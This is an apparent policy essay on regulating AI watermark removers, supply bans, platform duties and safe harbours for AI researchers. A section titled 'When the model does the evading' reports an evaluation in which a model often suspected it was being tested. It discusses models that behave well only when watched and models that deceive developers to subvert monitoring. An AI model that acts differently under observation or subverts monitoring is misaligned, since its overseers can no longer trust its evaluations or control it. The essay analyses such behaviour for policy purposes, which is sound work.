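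Between 2021 and 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that had failed to keep messages their bankers sent about business on WhatsApp and other apps. Regulators didn't try to ban the apps. Penalizing firms that fail to keep records would also suit agent logs, since the person most likely to disable them is an insider who already has permission to change the settings and doesn't need to buy a tool.

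### Testers and people at work

Testers often have to do what these rules would forbid. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a judge decided that researchers would not violate the CFAA by breaking job sites' terms of service to create fake profiles and check for discrimination. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Sites can still close a researcher's account, and the department's policy doesn't stop private companies from suing.

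Several groups supported Perplexity's appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says that the institute and the ACLU urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, an AI research group, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

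A few months after the Copyright Office decided that section 1201 wasn't holding back AI testers, Microsoft claimed in its case that bypassing its content filters violated that section. Few people would object to using this claim against sellers of stolen access, but if a court accepted it in general terms, a researcher who shared a program for testing the same filters might be sued too.

An employer might use an AI agent to read staff messages, measure how fast people work or flag those who seem unproductive. A law against tools that "defeat AI monitoring" could also cover a program that keeps such an agent out of a worker's private email, even though the program doesn't hide an AI system from oversight. Lawmakers would need to specify that the ban covers only tools that defeat the monitoring of agents.

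Some workers do use such tools to deceive. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had faked keyboard activity to look busy. The bank could discipline them under its own rules, without a ban on the devices. The driver who jammed GPS near Newark airport also wanted to escape his employer's tracking, but his jammer endangered aircraft, and a program that blocks an agent from an inbox does not.

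The EU has put some limits on employers instead. Since February 2025, it has barred them from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Once the postponed rules take effect, employers will also have to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system at work, including one that monitors and evaluates performance. Workers who know how they are monitored, and can challenge it, have less reason to evade it.

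### When the model does the evading

A ban can target the seller of a jammer, but a model may behave differently when it believes someone is watching, without using any tool. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to trust.

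A model that behaved well only when tested would resemble Volkswagen's cars more than an add-on device. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but the model's behaviour might be unintended. It could arise in training because the model got better scores when it behaved well in situations that looked like tests. In that case, nobody would have the purpose that a purpose-based ban requires, and a ban based on effect would amount to a ban on the model itself.

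Customers can't do much about it either, because they usually don't know how a company trained its model and can't retrain it. The legal duty therefore belongs with the developer, who can change the training, study the model's internal workings, disguise tests as ordinary work and limit what the model may do without approval.

Some laws already take this approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The EU's AI Act requires companies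 with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Developers that look harder will have more to report, though, so a reporting duty on its own could give them an incentive not to look. Requiring them to run particular tests, and to give outside testers enough access to run their own, would reduce that incentive. The outside testers would also need legal protection when they try to get a model past its monitors, since that is how they find out whether the monitors work.

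## What kind of rule would deter evasion at the least cost to lawful users?

To reduce the removal of AI marks, a government can act against people who own removal tools, businesses that supply them, platforms that list them, people who use them to deceive, or AI companies whose marks come off too easily. It can also rely on existing law.

| Option | What the authorities must prove | Who enforces it | What it misses | Whom it endangers |
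|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on possession | The person had the tool, usually for a bad purpose | Police | Tools nobody finds; web services whose customers never hold the program | Researchers, reporters and people who downloaded a program out of curiosity |
| Ban on commercial supply and advertising | The seller designed or marketed the tool for removal | Regulators and attorneys general, sometimes AI companies | Free programs, sellers abroad, people's own methods | Makers of ordinary editing software; researchers who publish code |
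| Duty on intermediaries to remove listings | The platform knew about a listing and left it up | Regulators | Reworded listings and private channels | Developers whose lawful tools disappear by mistake |
| Heavier penalty for deception | The deception and a deliberate removal | Prosecutors and consumer agencies | Deceivers nobody catches | People whose files lost a mark by accident, if the law ignores intent |
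| Duty on AI providers to make marks robust | The mark failed a test it should have passed | Regulators | Models people run themselves; complete rewrites | Small developers; users, if marks carry personal data |
| No new law | An existing offence, such as fraud | Existing authorities | Open trade in removers | People whom deceivers target |

### Banning possession or supply

No one seems to have seriously proposed banning possession of watermark removers. Police would have to search people's computers to enforce it. A legislature could limit the ban to people with a criminal purpose, as New South Wales did for encrypted phones, but police who could prove that purpose would often already have evidence of the planned fraud.

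The main American proposal for a supply ban is the Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced it on 25 June, with support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several songwriters' groups. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

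The 2023 version relied on contracts. The new one would forbid anyone to "deliberately manufacture, import, or offer to the public" certain removal tools. It adapts the three tests in section 1201 and adds a requirement that somebody promote or market the tool for removal. That would protect a photo-editing program whose maker never mentions AI marks. Two of the tests also require a link to deception, but the test for tools with few other uses does not. A seller could therefore break the law by promoting a label remover to artists who dislike the logo. The bill covers only pictures, video and sound, so humanizers and text-watermark removers would stay legal.

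The US attorney general, state attorneys general, AI providers and platforms could sue. Damages could reach $2,500 for each act, product or offer, or $25,000 per violation, and a court could triple them for a repeat offence within three years. A service that removed watermarks from 10,000 pictures might owe up to $25 million. Allowing companies to sue would make enforcement less dependent on politics, but it would also encourage lawsuits against competitors, like Lexmark's over printer cartridge chips.

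The bill bars courts from imposing a "prior restraint" on protected speech. That clause would probably give publishers of code little protection, because the DMCA has almost the same one and a judge still ordered a magazine to take down DeCSS.

Banning only the advertising of watermark removal for deception would restrict fewer people. Violations would also be easier to prove, since the advertisement is the evidence.

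### Duties on platforms

Recent American proposals mostly require platforms to preserve marks. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reports that New York's governor wanted AI providers to tag content and major platforms to keep the tags. Requiring platforms to take down listings for tools that remove marks would go further, and would probably need an exception to Section 230 in the United States. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hosts to accept reports of illegal products, so a ban on these tools would bring listings for them under that system.

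A platform that fears a penalty will tend to delete any code that might be illegal, as GitHub did with youtube-dl. To limit mistakes, a law could require the complainant to identify the illegal feature and let the developer reply before the platform removes the code.

### Heavier penalties for deception

The *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (COPIED Act, 2025) would make removing a mark a separate civil violation if the removal furthers a deceptive practice. Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, said it would help "crack down on harmful and deceptive AI-generated content", according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

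Many other bills would apply even without deception. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 American and EU bills and laws from 2022 to early 2025. Seven would forbid anyone to remove a disclosure. The researchers found that only Ohio's was limited to removal meant to conceal that AI made the content, though they seem to have overlooked a similar limit in the COPIED Act.

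A legislature could also lengthen the sentence for fraud when the offender removed a watermark. Similarly, under a 2004 federal law, knowingly using a falsely registered domain name to commit a federal felony can double the maximum sentence, with the increase capped at seven years.

Proving that someone removed a mark is hard, but a prosecutor would need that proof only for the extra penalty, not for the fraud conviction. The law should apply that penalty only to deliberate removal, because taking a screenshot can also delete metadata. Edwards worries that a missing mark could become evidence of wrongdoing, but also expects lawyers to argue the opposite, that a missing mark proves nothing because removal tools exist.

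### Stronger marks

EU and Californian law already require marks that are hard to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A US House bill reintroduced in April 2026, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, would have the federal standards agency NIST organise work on marking standards and let the FTC act against companies that do not comply, according to S&P Global.

The difficulty is defining "robust". An image mark may survive cropping but not compression, or the reverse. Fábrega and colleagues found that all ten documents that mentioned robustness did so only in general terms. They also point out that the most robust visible mark would cover the whole picture. Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill* complained that an earlier Californian requirement for a "maximally indelible" watermark held companies to a standard that kept changing. A regulator could list the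 edits a mark must survive and update that list on fixed dates.

This option would do little about models that people run themselves because, according to Fábrega and colleagues, every existing watermark for them is trivial to remove.

### Leaving the law alone

Prosecutors can already charge someone who sells fakes, and universities can already punish cheating. Edwards is sceptical of labelling duties in general because unscrupulous people evade them, and cites the "hopeless history of mandatory spam labelling". Fábrega and colleagues have "serious concerns" about making removal a crime, though they don't oppose all regulation.

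If nothing changes, sellers can keep openly advertising watermark removal. How much that matters depends on how many customers would give up if the advertised services closed.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to remove an AI mark. Seventy would use an advertised web service, 20 an open-source program and 10 their own method. If a supply ban closes every such service, and half of the 70 customers give up while the rest find another way, the ban stops 35 of the 100 people.

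The reduction in the number of people evading detection is the number who use evasion services, multiplied by the share of that business the ban closes and by the share of displaced customers who give up.

| Invented case | People using services | Business closed | Displaced customers who give up | Fewer removals per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 100% | 50% | 35 |
| Many sellers move abroad | 70 | 40% | 50% | 14 |
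| Free programs are easy to find | 70 | 100% | 20% | 14 |
| Most people already use free programs | 30 | 100% | 50% | 15 |
| All three problems together | 30 | 40% | 20% | 2.4 |

A ban's effect on deception also depends on who gives up. Suppose 20 of the 70 service customers mean to deceive someone and 50 have harmless reasons. If half of each group give up, removal falls by 35 and the ban stops 10 deceivers. But deceivers have more to gain by persisting. If only 4 of them give up, along with 31 harmless customers, removal still falls by 35, though most of the people who gave up meant no harm. Something similar seems to have happened with Tornado Cash, whose law-abiding users left in disproportionate numbers after the sanctions.

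Suppose each prevented deception is worth 100 points, each harmless customer who gives up loses 5 points, and enforcement and abandoned research subtract 200 points. If the ban stops 10 deceivers and 25 harmless customers give up, the net benefit is 1,000 − 125 − 200 = 675 points. If it stops only 4 deceivers and 31 harmless customers give up, the net benefit is 400 − 155 − 200 = 45 points. In the second case, the ban would do more harm than good if it closed less than about 82% of the services' business.

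If a heavier penalty for deception cost the same to enforce, it would gain 100 points by deterring just three deceivers, because it would not affect harmless users. A supply ban makes most sense when customers depend on a supplier that is hard to replace, such as one that provides disguised accounts.

### Exemptions for lawful removal

The prosecutor has to prove intent to deceive if it is part of the offence, but if a law bans all watermark removal and then exempts honest purposes, the accused often has to show that an exemption applies. Lawful users are therefore safer when the offence requires intent to deceive, though some still need exemptions.

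The AI Labeling Act lets "a researcher acting in good faith" remove or tamper with a disclosure to test its robustness or improve detection. The exemption doesn't mention making or offering a tool, which is what the bill mainly forbids. A judge might read the exemption as covering tools, but a scientist who released attack code would be taking a risk. A better exemption would cover writing the code, sharing it and publishing it with the results. The bill also doesn't define "researcher", so an independent developer like Guillaume Meyer might qualify. Excluding anyone who sells removal as a service would keep out most commercial sellers without requiring researchers to work at a university.

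The bill has no exemption for journalism. It would forbid people to knowingly help or conceal the circumvention of a disclosure, for financial benefit, by distributing AI content without the required mark. A newspaper that printed an unmarked deepfake to expose it would have a good defence, since it would be revealing the circumvention, but with an explicit exemption it wouldn't have to argue this. The exemption should depend on what the person is doing, because otherwise courts or officials would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

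The bill doesn't require marks to contain a user's personal information, but they must record the AI system, its version, and the date and time. Even a record without a name can identify someone. Techdirt describes a fictional scenario from WITNESS in which a human rights group leaves its name out of footage from a war zone, but a government can link the footage to the group because the same software signature appears in the group's public archive. A privacy exemption that covered only names would not have helped. The group needs to be able to remove the whole record, provided that doing so doesn't mislead anyone about whether AI made the footage.

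The bill requires visible labels to be accessible to people with disabilities where feasible, but it does not address labels that cover captions or a sign-language interpreter. An exemption could let someone move such a label or replace it with an equally clear notice. People who convert files into accessible formats also need protection if the conversion loses metadata.

Fábrega and colleagues warn that ordinary processing, such as image compression, translation and even software that tidies spaces in text, can remove marks. The AI Labeling Act would forbid large platforms to remove disclosures and doesn't limit the ban to deliberate removal, so a platform that resized a picture might break the law. The FTC could write exceptions. California's rule for platforms is safer because it covers only knowing removal.

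### Statutes, prosecutors and company promises

A statutory exemption gives lawful users the most dependable protection, because it binds prosecutors and can also stop private lawsuits. But it is slow to change, and a carelessly worded exemption can leave out the people it was meant to protect.

Prosecutors' guidance is quicker to write and can allow for unusual cases. Under the British guidance on section 3A, prosecutors consider whether the tool is sold through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful purposes. This may save a researcher from a trial, but the researcher must rely on the prosecutor's judgement and can still be sued. A government can also reverse its enforcement policy, as the US government did with defeat devices.

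Only the AI company can promise not to close a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended some researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. To keep companies from choosing only researchers they liked, they suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for people, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

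*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends protection from lawsuits and suspensions, but only for researchers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. It points out that companies can promise much of this by contract without waiting for a law.

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that companies can adopt, on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). HackerOne wrote it partly because the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research doesn't clearly cover all AI research.

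There seems to be no public count of companies that have adopted the AI version. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research gives some idea of how slowly these promises spread. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (pwnkit, 2026) found the older safe harbour in 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29%.

The largest AI companies keep more control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of outside testers. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people looking for security vulnerabilities and asks them to coordinate when they publish. It is unclear whether a weak text watermark would count as a vulnerability.

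Companies have made more progress on receiving reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure but only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the researchers' shared reporting form, which makes flaws easier to report but doesn't protect the people who find them.

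A legislature that banned removers would need to write the research exemption into the statute, since company promises can't stop a prosecution.

### Sellers abroad

The AI Labeling Act would ban importing removal tools, but import bans suit physical goods better than downloads. American authorities could press app stores, advertising networks and payment firms to stop dealing with a foreign seller, but they would have little control over a free program hosted on a foreign server.

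China has a similar problem with unmarked content from services meant for foreign customers, and the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks solving it would probably require international coordination.

Governments should cooperate only on cases that involve deception. If cooperation covered every removal of a label, a democratic country might have to help another government find a critic who had deleted one for self-protection.

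### Checking whether the rule works

Measurement has to begin before the rule takes effect. Investigators could search for removers with a fixed list of phrases, buy a sample and test it on newly marked files. They could also upload marked and stripped files to large platforms and record how many of each the platforms label. Repeating these tests every six months would show whether removers became harder to find, more expensive or less effective. If the law left out text, as the AI Labeling Act does, text removers would stay legal and could serve as a rough comparison, though the two markets could differ for other reasons.

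Enforcement reports should count cases against removers separately, which China's campaign totals do not. The reports should also include wrongful takedowns and complaints from researchers, because a government that publishes only its successes can't judge how much the rule harms lawful users.

The AI Labeling Act would have NIST form a working group to set standards and suggest ways to counter circumvention. If everyone met their deadlines, NIST would send Congress a report about 21 months after the bill became law. The group would then normally dissolve, but the ban on tools has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't require a count of removers before the ban starts.

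An expiry date, perhaps after four years, would make Congress vote on whether to keep the ban. Sellers might wait for it to lapse, and legislators might renew it out of habit. Publishing the test results several months before the vote would make a routine renewal harder to defend if removers were still as easy to buy as before the ban.
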